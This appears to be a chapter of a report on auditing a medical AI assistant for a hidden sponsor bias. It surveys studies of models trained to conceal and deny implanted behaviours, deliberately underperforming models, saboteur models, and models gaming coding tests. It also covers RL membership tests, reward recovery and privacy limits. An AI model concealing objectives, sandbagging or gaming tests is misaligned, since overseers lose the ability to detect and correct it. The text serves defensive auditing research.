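Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The model's own answers revealed little about the objective. When Marks and colleagues made the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when they made it complete a description of the assistant's odd behaviour. In the replication, both methods almost always failed.

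The replicated model's explanations of its own behaviour also changed. A user asked why it had given a figure both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28. Before the third stage, its answer cited biases in reward models. Afterwards, its answer was that it found the format helpful. The hospital should therefore give little weight to the assistant's own account of why it recommended a drug.

Automated auditors have also attempted the original test. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that found the objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%, because a single agent tended to stick to its early guesses. The agents depended on tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data, neither of which the hospital has.

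### AuditBench

Testing one model with one objective can't show which methods work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, arise in particular circumstances.

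The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other used 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaved that way. They then trained every model not to admit its behaviour, half of them using only examples of suitable denials and half using a method called KTO, which also penalises admissions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two implanting methods and two concealment methods.

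Sheshadri and colleagues report that using KTO to train models against admitting their behaviour reduced the admission rate from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for models trained on demonstrations.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens of its own, then submitted up to ten descriptions of the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set. The table gives some of the results:

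| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User-message sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| One of these three methods, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a separate automated audit, Petri | 30.9% |
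| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any chat. In user-message sampling, it writes the user's side of the conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer. The helper model supplied 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time.

User-message sampling worked especially well on the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour, because the agent had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. But when the models wrote the user's messages, those messages often introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher. The agent then introduced itself the same way, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of these models.

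Success rates differed greatly between the two ways of implanting a behaviour. On models trained on documents, text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% of attempts after the milder training against admissions and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. The hardest models were those trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. On these, the tools averaged 22.2%, and none improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

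A vendor that promoted a drug through its training dialogues would be using demonstrations, so the hospital should expect results closer to 31% than to 87%. If the vendor had not trained the assistant to deny the preference, the search might be easier.

### Why black-box tools did better than internal ones

AuditBench's five internal tools read or altered the models' activations, yet the three best tools used only text. One reason is that most of the internal tools examined activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. If a behaviour appears only when someone mentions a particular law, those prompts may never activate anything related to it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) explains its results similarly, suggesting that a model can refuse a direct question without using the knowledge it is hiding, which leaves little for an internal tool to detect.

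The agent also had trouble interpreting the internal tools' output. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. An internal tool correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The changes meant to increase honesty made some models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

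The internal tools did help on some models. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts on one of these models. It succeeded eight times with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics, and 14 times with another that describes activations in words. Text completion and prefilling with the helper each led to 15 successes.

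The helper's prompts accounted for most of the difference. Without the helper, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. A better way of presenting internal evidence might therefore change the ranking. The three successful tools also require control of the raw prompt.

### What ten guesses do to the results

If the agent submitted ten different guesses each time and no more than one was correct, a success rate of 58.0% means that only 5.8% of its guesses were right, or about one in 17. With ordinary chat, the figure would be one in 28.

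Every model in the benchmark also has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is told that one exists. The results therefore can't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. The hospital doesn't know whether its vendor has hidden anything, so it would have to test each of the ten guesses on new prompts.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included honest models in a blind test at the UK AI Security Institute. One team fine-tuned five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. It gave some of them distracting habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. After 160 hours, a second team had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly accused all three honest models. An odd habit in the hospital's assistant is likewise weak evidence of a hidden objective.

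Auditors do better when nobody has trained the model to conceal anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher working with an automated agent examined five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because only a few of the thousands of conversations were incriminating. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The hospital should also read the most suspicious answers itself, even if the averages look normal.

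### Auditors that can read the training data

An auditor with the fine-tuning data might seem to have little left to discover. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested this with an AI agent that looked for harmful fine-tuning. They used 13 fine-tuned GPT models. Eight had been through known attacks designed to get past a provider's checks, and five had ordinary training. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of audits of the eight attacked models that it flagged:

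| What the agent could use | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the fine-tuned and original models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Answers and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools, including data summaries and tailored tests | 56.2% | 60.1% |

In the first row, which is closest to the hospital's position with text-only access, the agent did hardly better than guessing. Many of the models misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular phrase, instruction or code. The agent could often work out these triggers from the data, then use them in its questions and tests. The data was therefore most useful for deciding what to ask the model.

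Even with every tool, the agent missed 44% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. That rate is a rough estimate because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, which is weak evidence of how the agent would judge other harmless models. Some of the false alarms were also partly justified. One model trained on a rarely used language, for example, sometimes failed to refuse dangerous requests, though nobody had intended that.

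Egler and colleagues detected more attacks by repeating the audit. They had ten agents examine a model's data and answers, then gave the reports to another agent for a final decision. This detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. The hospital could likewise run several separate searches and investigate the suspicions that recur.

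### Why the data doesn't settle the objective

The hardest attack to detect involved subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model fine-tuned only on number sequences from another model can acquire that model's obsession with cats, although the effect is fragile and depends on the LoRA rank and the prompt. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) shows that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

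The outcome can also be hard to predict when the data is openly harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5% of a harmful dataset led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% led to them only 20% of the time. The outcome also depends on context. Of the three datasets of insecure code that Egler and colleagues used, one made a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, but another, which presented the code as educational, did not.

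In all these cases, an auditor could have every training record and still not know what the model had learned. The model's behavior also depends on the base model, the training method and the context in which people use it. If the vendor used reinforcement learning, the auditor may also be unable to tell from the prompts alone which answers were rewarded.

The hospital should still ask for the data, because a dialogue that praises the sponsor's drug for no medical reason would be an excellent lead. But the assistant could be biased even if the hospital found no such dialogue, and any it did find might have had no effect. The hospital would need to test the assistant's answers to find out.

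### Using further training to expose a hidden behaviour

If the vendor offers a fine-tuning interface, the hospital can train the assistant a little more and see how it changes. Taylor and colleagues did this in the second part of their test. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the hidden abilities of the two underperforming models. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

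Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, restrict how much the model can change during this training. They fine-tune it on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour, but update only a random 3% to 25% of the available weights. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up with fewer changes than one that doesn't. They measure this as

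recovered share = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after unrestricted training)

For example, other researchers had found through a large search that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Updating 5% of the weights in a LoRA gave a recovered share of 0.64 for this behaviour. The share was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the search hadn't found.

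The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. Training too many weights removed the difference, because every model then learned the behaviour, and training too few taught the models nothing.

The hospital could train one copy of the assistant to promote the sponsor's drug and another to promote a rival. If the assistant learned to promote the sponsor's drug much more easily than the rival, and the base model did not, the hospital would have reason to investigate further. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. Commercial fine-tuning interfaces would also need changes to support the method.

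### A search for the sponsor's drug

The hospital has an important advantage because it knows who would benefit. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that text-only methods exposed a model's hidden loyalty to a politician only when the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and rarely even then. They also repeated some of their audits with other politicians' names as a control. The hospital can similarly repeat its audits with other drugs' names.

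**Writing matched prompts.** The hospital's pharmacists could write several hundred patient cases in which the sponsor's drug and a rival are equally suitable. Each case would have two versions:

- My doctor suggested the rival drug. Should I ask for the sponsor's drug instead?
- My doctor suggested the sponsor's drug. Should I ask for the rival drug instead?

The patient's age, symptoms and history would be the same in both versions. The hospital would send each version in a new conversation, then hide the drug names in the answers before a person or another language model judges whether each answer supports the switch. An assistant that tends to agree with patients or defer to doctors would treat both versions alike, so only a difference between them would count as evidence of a concealed objective.

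Let b be the number of cases in which the assistant supports a switch to the sponsor's drug but not a switch to the rival, and c the number in which it does the opposite. McNemar's test, which Taylor and colleagues used to confirm that their models really underperformed, compares the two numbers:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose that in 300 cases b is 45 and c is 15. Then z = 30 / √60 ≈ 3.9, and the p-value is about 0.0001. The assistant favours the sponsor's drug by 30 cases in 300, or 10 percentage points.

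**Choosing the number of cases.** The hospital should decide how many cases to use before it sees any results. Let u be the share of cases it expects to favour the sponsor, v the share it expects to favour the rival, and d the difference between them. For a p-value threshold of 0.01 and a 90% chance of detecting the difference, it needs about

n = [2.58 × √(u + v) + 1.28 × √(u + v − d²)]² / d²

If u is 15% and v is 5%, n is 293. If u and v differ by only 5 points and the total share of uneven cases is still 20%, n rises to about 1,200. Each case should involve a different patient, because 300 rewordings of one case would reveal little about how the assistant treats other patients.

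If the hospital tests ten hypotheses from an open-ended search, it should lower the threshold for each to 0.001. It would then need about 410 new cases per hypothesis to detect a 10-point difference.

A bias that affects only some patients is much harder to find in a mixed sample. Suppose the assistant favours the drug by 10 points among patients over 70, who make up a tenth of the cases, and treats everyone else impartially. The overall difference would be one point, and detecting it would take about 30,000 cases. If the hospital suspected this group from the start, 293 cases about patients over 70 would be enough. The hospital should therefore look for suspicious patterns by age, condition and insurance in its early search, and keep a separate set of cases for the final test.

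**Comparing with the base model.** The assistant might favour the sponsor's drug only because it is better known, in which case the base model could favour it too. To check, the hospital can run the same cases on both models and score each model's answers in each case +1 if they favour the sponsor, −1 if they favour the rival and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts the base model's score from the assistant's case by case and tests whether the average difference is above zero. This takes more data than testing the assistant alone, because both models' scores are uncertain. If the assistant favours the drug by 10 points and the base model by 2, the hospital would need about 900 cases, or fewer if the two models tend to favour the same drug in the same cases.

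A negative result doesn't rule out a bias. If 30 of 300 cases favoured the sponsor and 30 favoured the rival, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 5 points in the rival's favour to 5 points in the sponsor's. The model could still have a smaller bias, or a larger one in situations that the cases didn't cover.

If the bias remains without the system prompt and the base model doesn't share it, the fine-tuning is the most likely source. The hospital can then test the sponsor's other products, and rival drugs that are equally new or expensive, to see which rule best predicts the assistant's choices.

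Even a consistent preference for the sponsor's products wouldn't prove that the vendor intended it. The licensed dialogues might come from clinics that already prescribed those products heavily, and an assistant trained on them could learn the same preference. The hospital could reasonably demand a correction, but it would need contracts, emails or training records to show that the sponsor had paid for the preference.

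## Recovering prompts and rewards after reinforcement learning

Most tests for records and datasets check for signs that the vendor trained the model to predict a particular text. In reinforcement learning, the vendor instead rewards answers the model writes itself. Suppose the vendor took only the patients' questions from the leaked dialogues, had the assistant answer them, and used a program to score the answers. The vendor would not have trained the model on the doctors' replies, so a test that computes the loss on them would probably find nothing.

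In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a program gives each answer a reward. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a question about a drug dose eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned almost nothing from the question.

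### Why likelihood tests lose their signal

In *From Representation to Readout* (October 2026), Dai, Hu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 640 mathematics prompts. They planned to test for 64 of these as members, and held out another 64 problems as non-members. The reward depended on the final answer, with a small bonus for formatting, and never on the published solution. For the supervised comparison, they trained copies of the model to predict the published solutions.

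| Training | AUC of the loss attack |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.491 |
| On the solutions, one pass | 0.661 |
| On the solutions, two passes | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning, same exposure as two passes | 0.494 |

Reinforcement learning raised the AUC by only 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.016, so there may have been no gain. The training clearly changed the model, though. Its accuracy on the training prompts rose from 54.9% to 71.8%, and its loss on the members' published solutions rose by 0.56. The loss on the non-members' solutions rose by almost exactly the same amount, so the loss couldn't separate the two groups.

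The model's answers did differ between members and non-members. Dai and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question. Before training, the model was right 14.1% of the time on members and 13.2% on non-members. Afterwards, those figures were 17.0% and 8.8%. The confidence interval for this 8.2-point gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9, and more of the gap came from the fall on non-members than from the rise on members. A difference this uncertain between two groups of 64 questions couldn't identify a single training prompt.

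Likelihood tests sometimes appear to work on reinforcement-learning prompts. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applied 18 membership tests to OLMo 2. The more effective tests had an average AUC of 0.90 on reinforcement-learning prompts from the school mathematics set GSM8K, and 0.88 on GSM8K problems from an earlier stage of training. Shi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of data. Since the developers had used GSM8K in both stages, the tests may have detected the earlier use. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the vendor used a prompt for reinforcement learning.

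### Comparing the model before and after training

If the vendor rewarded answers that a program can check, the auditor can run the same check. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, describe a test called DIBA that needs a prompt but no reference answer:

1. Sample eight answers to the prompt from the fine-tuned model and eight from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning.
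2. Check the answers and calculate each model's success rate.
3. Measure how far the token probabilities in the fine-tuned model's answers have moved from those of the earlier model.
4. Combine these measurements with a classifier trained on prompts whose membership is already known.

The main measurement in the third step is the average, over all tokens, of

q − ln q − 1, where q = p(earlier model) / p(fine-tuned model)

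A token whose probability hasn't changed scores zero. If training raised its probability from 0.2 to 0.6, q is 1/3 and the score is 0.43.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters on competition mathematics, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms. DIBA's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, and it identified between 7.3% and 15.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. None of the likelihood tests they adapted for comparison had an AUC above 0.645 or identified more than 1.6% of members.

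The test works only if the model learned something from the prompt. On problems that both models always solved, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55, because such prompts produce zero advantage. With those problems and the ones that neither model ever solved excluded, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.94. The false positives were mostly easy problems that the model had not trained on but had become better at by training on similar ones.

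To use DIBA, the auditor also needs log-probabilities from both models, a program that checks answers, and labelled prompts for the classifier. In the main experiments, these prompts came from the same source as the vendor's. A classifier trained on models from one algorithm often did much worse on models from the other. When Liu and colleagues estimated the log-probabilities from text alone for the GRPO models, the test caught fewer than 1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

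The hospital could use DIBA on dose calculations, which have right answers, but it would have no program to check most medical advice.

### Looking for answers that have become alike

Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied, which an auditor can measure from text alone. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, examined the reasoning of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model after 200 training steps. For 45% of the training prompts, its answers used at most two patterns of reasoning, compared with 22% of unseen prompts.

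The Min-kNN Distance test samples 32 answers to a prompt and compares every pair. The distance between two answers is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The test finds the distance from each answer to its closest neighbour and averages the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the model trained on the prompt.

In a smaller example, each prompt has four answers, and its score is the average of the three smallest closest-neighbour distances. A prompt with distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.20, while one with distances of 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 scores about 0.43, so the first is more likely to be a member of the training set.

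Across eight models with up to 32 billion parameters, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80 and averaged 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the best likelihood test. Part of the result may come from the choice of non-members. For four of the models, Zhang and colleagues compared training prompts with problems from other sources, including recent competitions, and a model's answers may vary more on harder problems whether or not it trained on them. The average AUC was 0.68 for the other four models, which trained on logic puzzles in a more controlled experiment.

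Rewording the training prompts hardly affected the test, reducing the AUC on one model from 0.72 to 0.71. The test could therefore still detect the hospital's questions if the vendor paraphrased them before training. The result also suggests that the test could flag a question the vendor never used if it closely resembles one the vendor did use.

Such methods can transfer poorly to new models. Self-Critique, an earlier test built specifically for reinforcement learning, had an average AUC of 0.51 in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison and 0.47 in Shi and colleagues' benchmark. The hospital would therefore have to try Min-kNN Distance on models it had trained on medical questions before relying on the method.

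### Preference data

A vendor can also train on preferences. Each record then consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Liu and colleagues describe an existing test, PREMIA, that checks whether training favoured the preferred answer:

score = p(preferred, fine-tuned) / p(preferred, base) − p(rejected, fine-tuned) / p(rejected, base)

If the preferred answer has become 1.5 times as likely and the rejected one 0.8 times as likely, the score is the difference, 0.7. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argues that DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, overfits them more than PPO, which trains through a separate reward model. Preference records should therefore be easier to detect after DPO than after PPO.

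Ordinary likelihood tests had an average AUC of only 0.50 on OLMo 2's DPO data, but none compared preferred answers with rejected ones. The hospital couldn't easily make that comparison, because if the vendor had used the doctors' replies as preferred answers, the hospital would have those replies but not the rejected answers.

### Distillation from a teacher

*Leaky Students* examines on-policy distillation in which the teacher assesses the student model's answers using a reference answer that the student doesn't see. The reference answer could therefore influence the student even though the student never trained to predict it. In one mathematics experiment, the loss on the reference answers had an AUC of only 0.516, where 0.5 is chance.

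The September 2026 attack, called Leaky, scores the student's own answers:

1. Train eight reference models in the same way as the student, using similar records but not the one under test.
2. Give the student the prompt and the reference answer, and sample eight answers.
3. For each token in those answers, calculate d, the student's log-probability minus the highest log-probability that any of the reference models gives.
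4. Keep each positive d unchanged, multiply each negative d by a small number α, and average the results.

Suppose an answer has four tokens with gaps of +0.6, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. Their plain average is −0.025, even though the student predicts the first token better than every reference model does. Multiplying the negative gaps by α = 0.1 raises the score to (0.6 − 0.07) / 4 ≈ 0.13. In the mathematics experiment, only about 7% of tokens had a positive gap.

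Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, Leaky had an average AUC of 0.875. The best competing test for each student averaged 0.614, but this rose to 0.826 when the competing tests scored the same sampled answers as Leaky. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring the student's own answers instead of the reference answer.

The attacker must know the base model, the teacher and the training settings, and have similar data. In the mathematics experiments, the AUC fell from 0.83–0.93 to 0.72–0.88 when the reference models were trained on a different public dataset.

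A text-only version checks whether the student's most likely next token matches the sampled answer at each position. It had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.85 and identified 8% to 41% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The hospital could use this version only if the vendor let it have the assistant continue a partial answer.

### Inferring the reward from the model's answers

Even if the hospital identified every training prompt, or extracted some as Barbero and colleagues did, it still wouldn't know which answers the vendor had rewarded. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a model's behaviour. Unlike an agent that searches for a hidden aim by asking questions, it produces a formula that can score any new answer.

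Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They knew the true reward because they had done the training themselves, using a program that gave higher rewards to less toxic text. Their method has four steps:

1. Treat the trained model's answers as demonstrations of what the reward favours, and answers from before reinforcement learning as counterexamples.
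2. Use the base model to convert each answer into a vector h.
3. Define the reward as R = w · h + b, and choose the weights w and the constant b so that demonstrations score higher than counterexamples by as wide a margin as possible.
4. Compare the result with the true reward.

In the third step, x is the demonstration's reward minus the counterexample's. The basic version minimises a loss of −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative, so a pair in the wrong order raises the loss by twice as much as a correctly ordered pair with the same reward gap lowers it.

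The recovered reward correctly classified 84.15% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. These figures probably overstate how well the reward was recovered, because Joselowitz and colleagues fitted it to sentences that already had toxicity labels, as a stand-in for perfect demonstrations. The accuracy also measures agreement with the labels, not with the true reward, which did slightly worse than the recovered one on the same task. In a simpler trial that used the models' own output, short sentences ending in a polite or insulting adjective, the recovered reward had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true one.

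An auditor with log-probabilities can sometimes estimate rewards more directly. Many vendors train a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of that penalty and the training has fully succeeded, then

R(answer) = β × ln(p(fine-tuned) / p(base)) + C

where C is the same for every answer to one prompt. If training made one answer three times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by β × ln 6, or 1.79β. This shows which answer the training favoured but not why. *IR³* (2026) instead fits a separate reward model that the auditor can take apart to look for the features it rewards.

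### Why the answers don't determine the reward

Different rewards can explain the same answers. In an invented example, a panel of doctors rates how well each recommendation suits a patient. Reward 1 is that rating, and reward 2 adds 4 to the rating when the recommendation is the sponsor's drug.

| Patient | Recommendation | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tested) | Sponsor's drug | 9 | 13 |
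| A (tested) | Rival drug | 6 | 6 |
| A (tested) | No drug | 2 | 2 |
| B (not tested) | Sponsor's drug | 5 | 9 |
| B (not tested) | Rival drug | 8 | 8 |

Both rewards put the three recommendations for patient A in the same order, so an auditor who has tested only patient A can't tell the rewards apart. They differ for patient B, where reward 1 favours the rival drug and reward 2 favours the sponsor's. Any bonus greater than −3 gives the same order for patient A, so infinitely many rewards fit the evidence, including some that penalise the sponsor's drug.

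Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 passes over the data. Eight of these models classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

### Which observations narrow the choice

The hospital could distinguish between the two rewards by testing patient B, for whom they predict different answers, but not by testing more patients like A. If the assistant always chooses the answer with the highest reward, the bonus is below 3 if it chooses the rival drug for patient B and above 3 if it chooses the sponsor's drug. A patient for whom the rival drug is better by only one point could then show whether the bonus is below 1. A real assistant's answers vary, so the hospital would have to sample each case many times.

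Comparisons of this kind cannot determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and adding 5 leaves the answers in the same order.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep track of the remaining uncertainty. Instead of one set of weights, they estimate a probability distribution over possible weights. They assume that the chance of a demonstration being preferred to a counterexample is

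1 / (1 + e^(−α(R(demonstration) − R(counterexample))))

where α controls how strongly a difference in reward affects the preference. They divided their pairs of answers into five rounds and updated the distribution after each one. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the distribution narrowed every time. The reward was also more uncertain for text unlike the pairs used to fit it, which tells an auditor where not to trust it.

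The auditor can also choose the pairs more carefully. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on pairs that the current reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. For the hospital, these would include cases where the sponsor's drug and a rival are about equally suitable for the patient, and cases where the assistant made an unexpected choice.

Another approach is to decide in advance which rewards to consider. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models to choose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing to care about one or the other. The method needs only text, and it worked on closed models from Anthropic,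 Google and OpenAI. When the researchers told the models to be kind or informative, the weights changed in the expected direction.

The hospital could similarly estimate weights for medical suitability, price, newness and the sponsor's name. It would miss any factor it left off the list. It should also estimate the same weights for the base model, because Murthy and colleagues found that the choice of base model seemed to affect the final weights more than the preference data or training algorithm did.

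### What a recovered reward is good for

A recovered reward can help the hospital decide what to read and test next. The hospital could score thousands of the assistant's answers with it, then read those that score highly despite giving poor medical advice.

Training a copy of the base model on the recovered reward can also show whether the suspected behaviour appears. When Joselowitz and colleagues did this with the smaller Pythia model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%. Training on the true reward lowered it to 6.7%. With the larger model, both rewards lowered the probability by less than two percentage points. A reward recovered from a badly trained small model raised the probability of toxic output to 16.5%.

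Bou and colleagues found a similar danger when they trained a model with a reward from the first round, before they had narrowed the possibilities. The model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or stopping abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward. Subtler aims may be harder to recover. When Bou and colleagues applied the method to helpfulness, the reward picked the right answer in only about 73% of pairs, even for a model with eight billion parameters.

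A successful copy shows that the recovered reward can produce the behaviour, but not that the vendor used it. The method will produce a reward for any model, even one that the vendor trained only on dialogues, without rewards. If the hospital's estimate includes a bonus for the sponsor's drug, the hospital should test whether the model favours that drug for new patients and ask the vendor for the program or instructions it used to score answers.

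## How an audit can expose the people in the data

The hospital can use a membership test to find out whether the vendor trained a model on a dialogue, but someone else could use the same test to learn something about the patient in it.

### The same test in other hands

Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a scheduling assistant on messages that patients sent to an HIV clinic. An employer has a copy of one message, in which an employee asks to move a Tuesday appointment without mentioning the clinic or an illness. The employer runs a membership test on the message, just as the hospital would. If the test flags the message as training data, the employer has evidence that the employee is a patient at an HIV clinic.

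The employer may also act on much weaker evidence than the hospital could use. Ilić and colleagues' test caught 17.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1% against Llama-2 fine-tuned with LoRA on news articles. If a test worked equally well here, and the employer started with a 1% suspicion, a positive result would raise that suspicion to 15%. Someone might lose a job over that result, even though it would be far too weak to support an accusation against a vendor.

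Huang and colleagues, who developed Distribution Provenance Audit, call methods that verify data use "structurally isomorphic" to privacy attacks. They showed this by using their own audit to work out how much each of two sources had contributed to a model's training data. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of court judgments from Delaware and Arizona, then compared each model's output with reference collections mixed in different proportions. The table gives the similarity scores:

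| True Delaware share | Reference 0% Delaware | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.647 | **0.823** | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.659 |
| 50% | 0.632 | 0.830 | **0.839** | 0.769 | 0.747 |
| 75% | 0.671 | 0.781 | 0.815 | **0.833** | 0.828 |

The highest score in each row is at the true share. Some margins are very small, such as 0.833 against 0.828, so an attacker would get only a rough estimate. Even so, if several clinics pooled their records, an outsider could estimate how much each contributed.

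The audit's sampling method also recovered more than 20% of the personal details in the training data. Some of that overlap may be coincidence. ChatGPT conversations written independently of the HealthCareMagic dialogues contained 23.8% of the personal details in those dialogues, presumably because common names and places recur. There is clearer evidence that the sampled text can help an attacker. When Huang and colleagues used it as reference data for a membership test on the Delaware judgments, the AUC was 0.72, compared with about 0.64 when they used legal text from another source.

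### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the records, so the same data can produce many different models. Let D be a dataset that contains a particular record, and D′ the same dataset without it. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

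P(model in S | trained on D) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S | trained on D′) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The δ term allows for rare exceptions and is normally tiny.

The limit on membership tests follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead the hospital's test to flag the record. If the vendor used the record, the probability of getting a model in S is the test's TPR. If the vendor didn't use it, that probability is the FPR. Therefore

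TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The definition covers every possible set of models, so the limit applies to every possible test, including ones that nobody has invented yet and ones that read the model's weights. With a negligible δ, it gives these maximum true positive rates:

| ε | e^ε | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
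| 4 | 55 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit | No limit | 30% |

At ε = 1, no test with an FPR of 1% can catch more than 2.7% of members. In the HIV example, a flag could raise the employer's suspicion from 1% to at most 2.7%. At ε = 8 and the same FPR, the formula gives a meaningless limit of 2,981%. The swapped version of the definition gives 99.97%, which still allows a test to catch nearly every member.

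The hospital can also use the inequality to check a vendor's claim about its privacy protection, because it implies that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If a test caught 17.6% of members at an FPR of 1%, ε would have to be at least ln 17.6 ≈ 2.9, and a vendor that claimed ε = 1 would be wrong. Du and colleagues note that membership tests are now widely used to audit privacy. To measure the two rates, the hospital would need the vendor to identify enough members and non-members to rule out a chance result.

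### Which evidence survives

A vendor that trains with ε = 1 protects its patients well, but it also removes almost all the evidence that it used any particular dialogue, whether or not it had a right to the dialogues.

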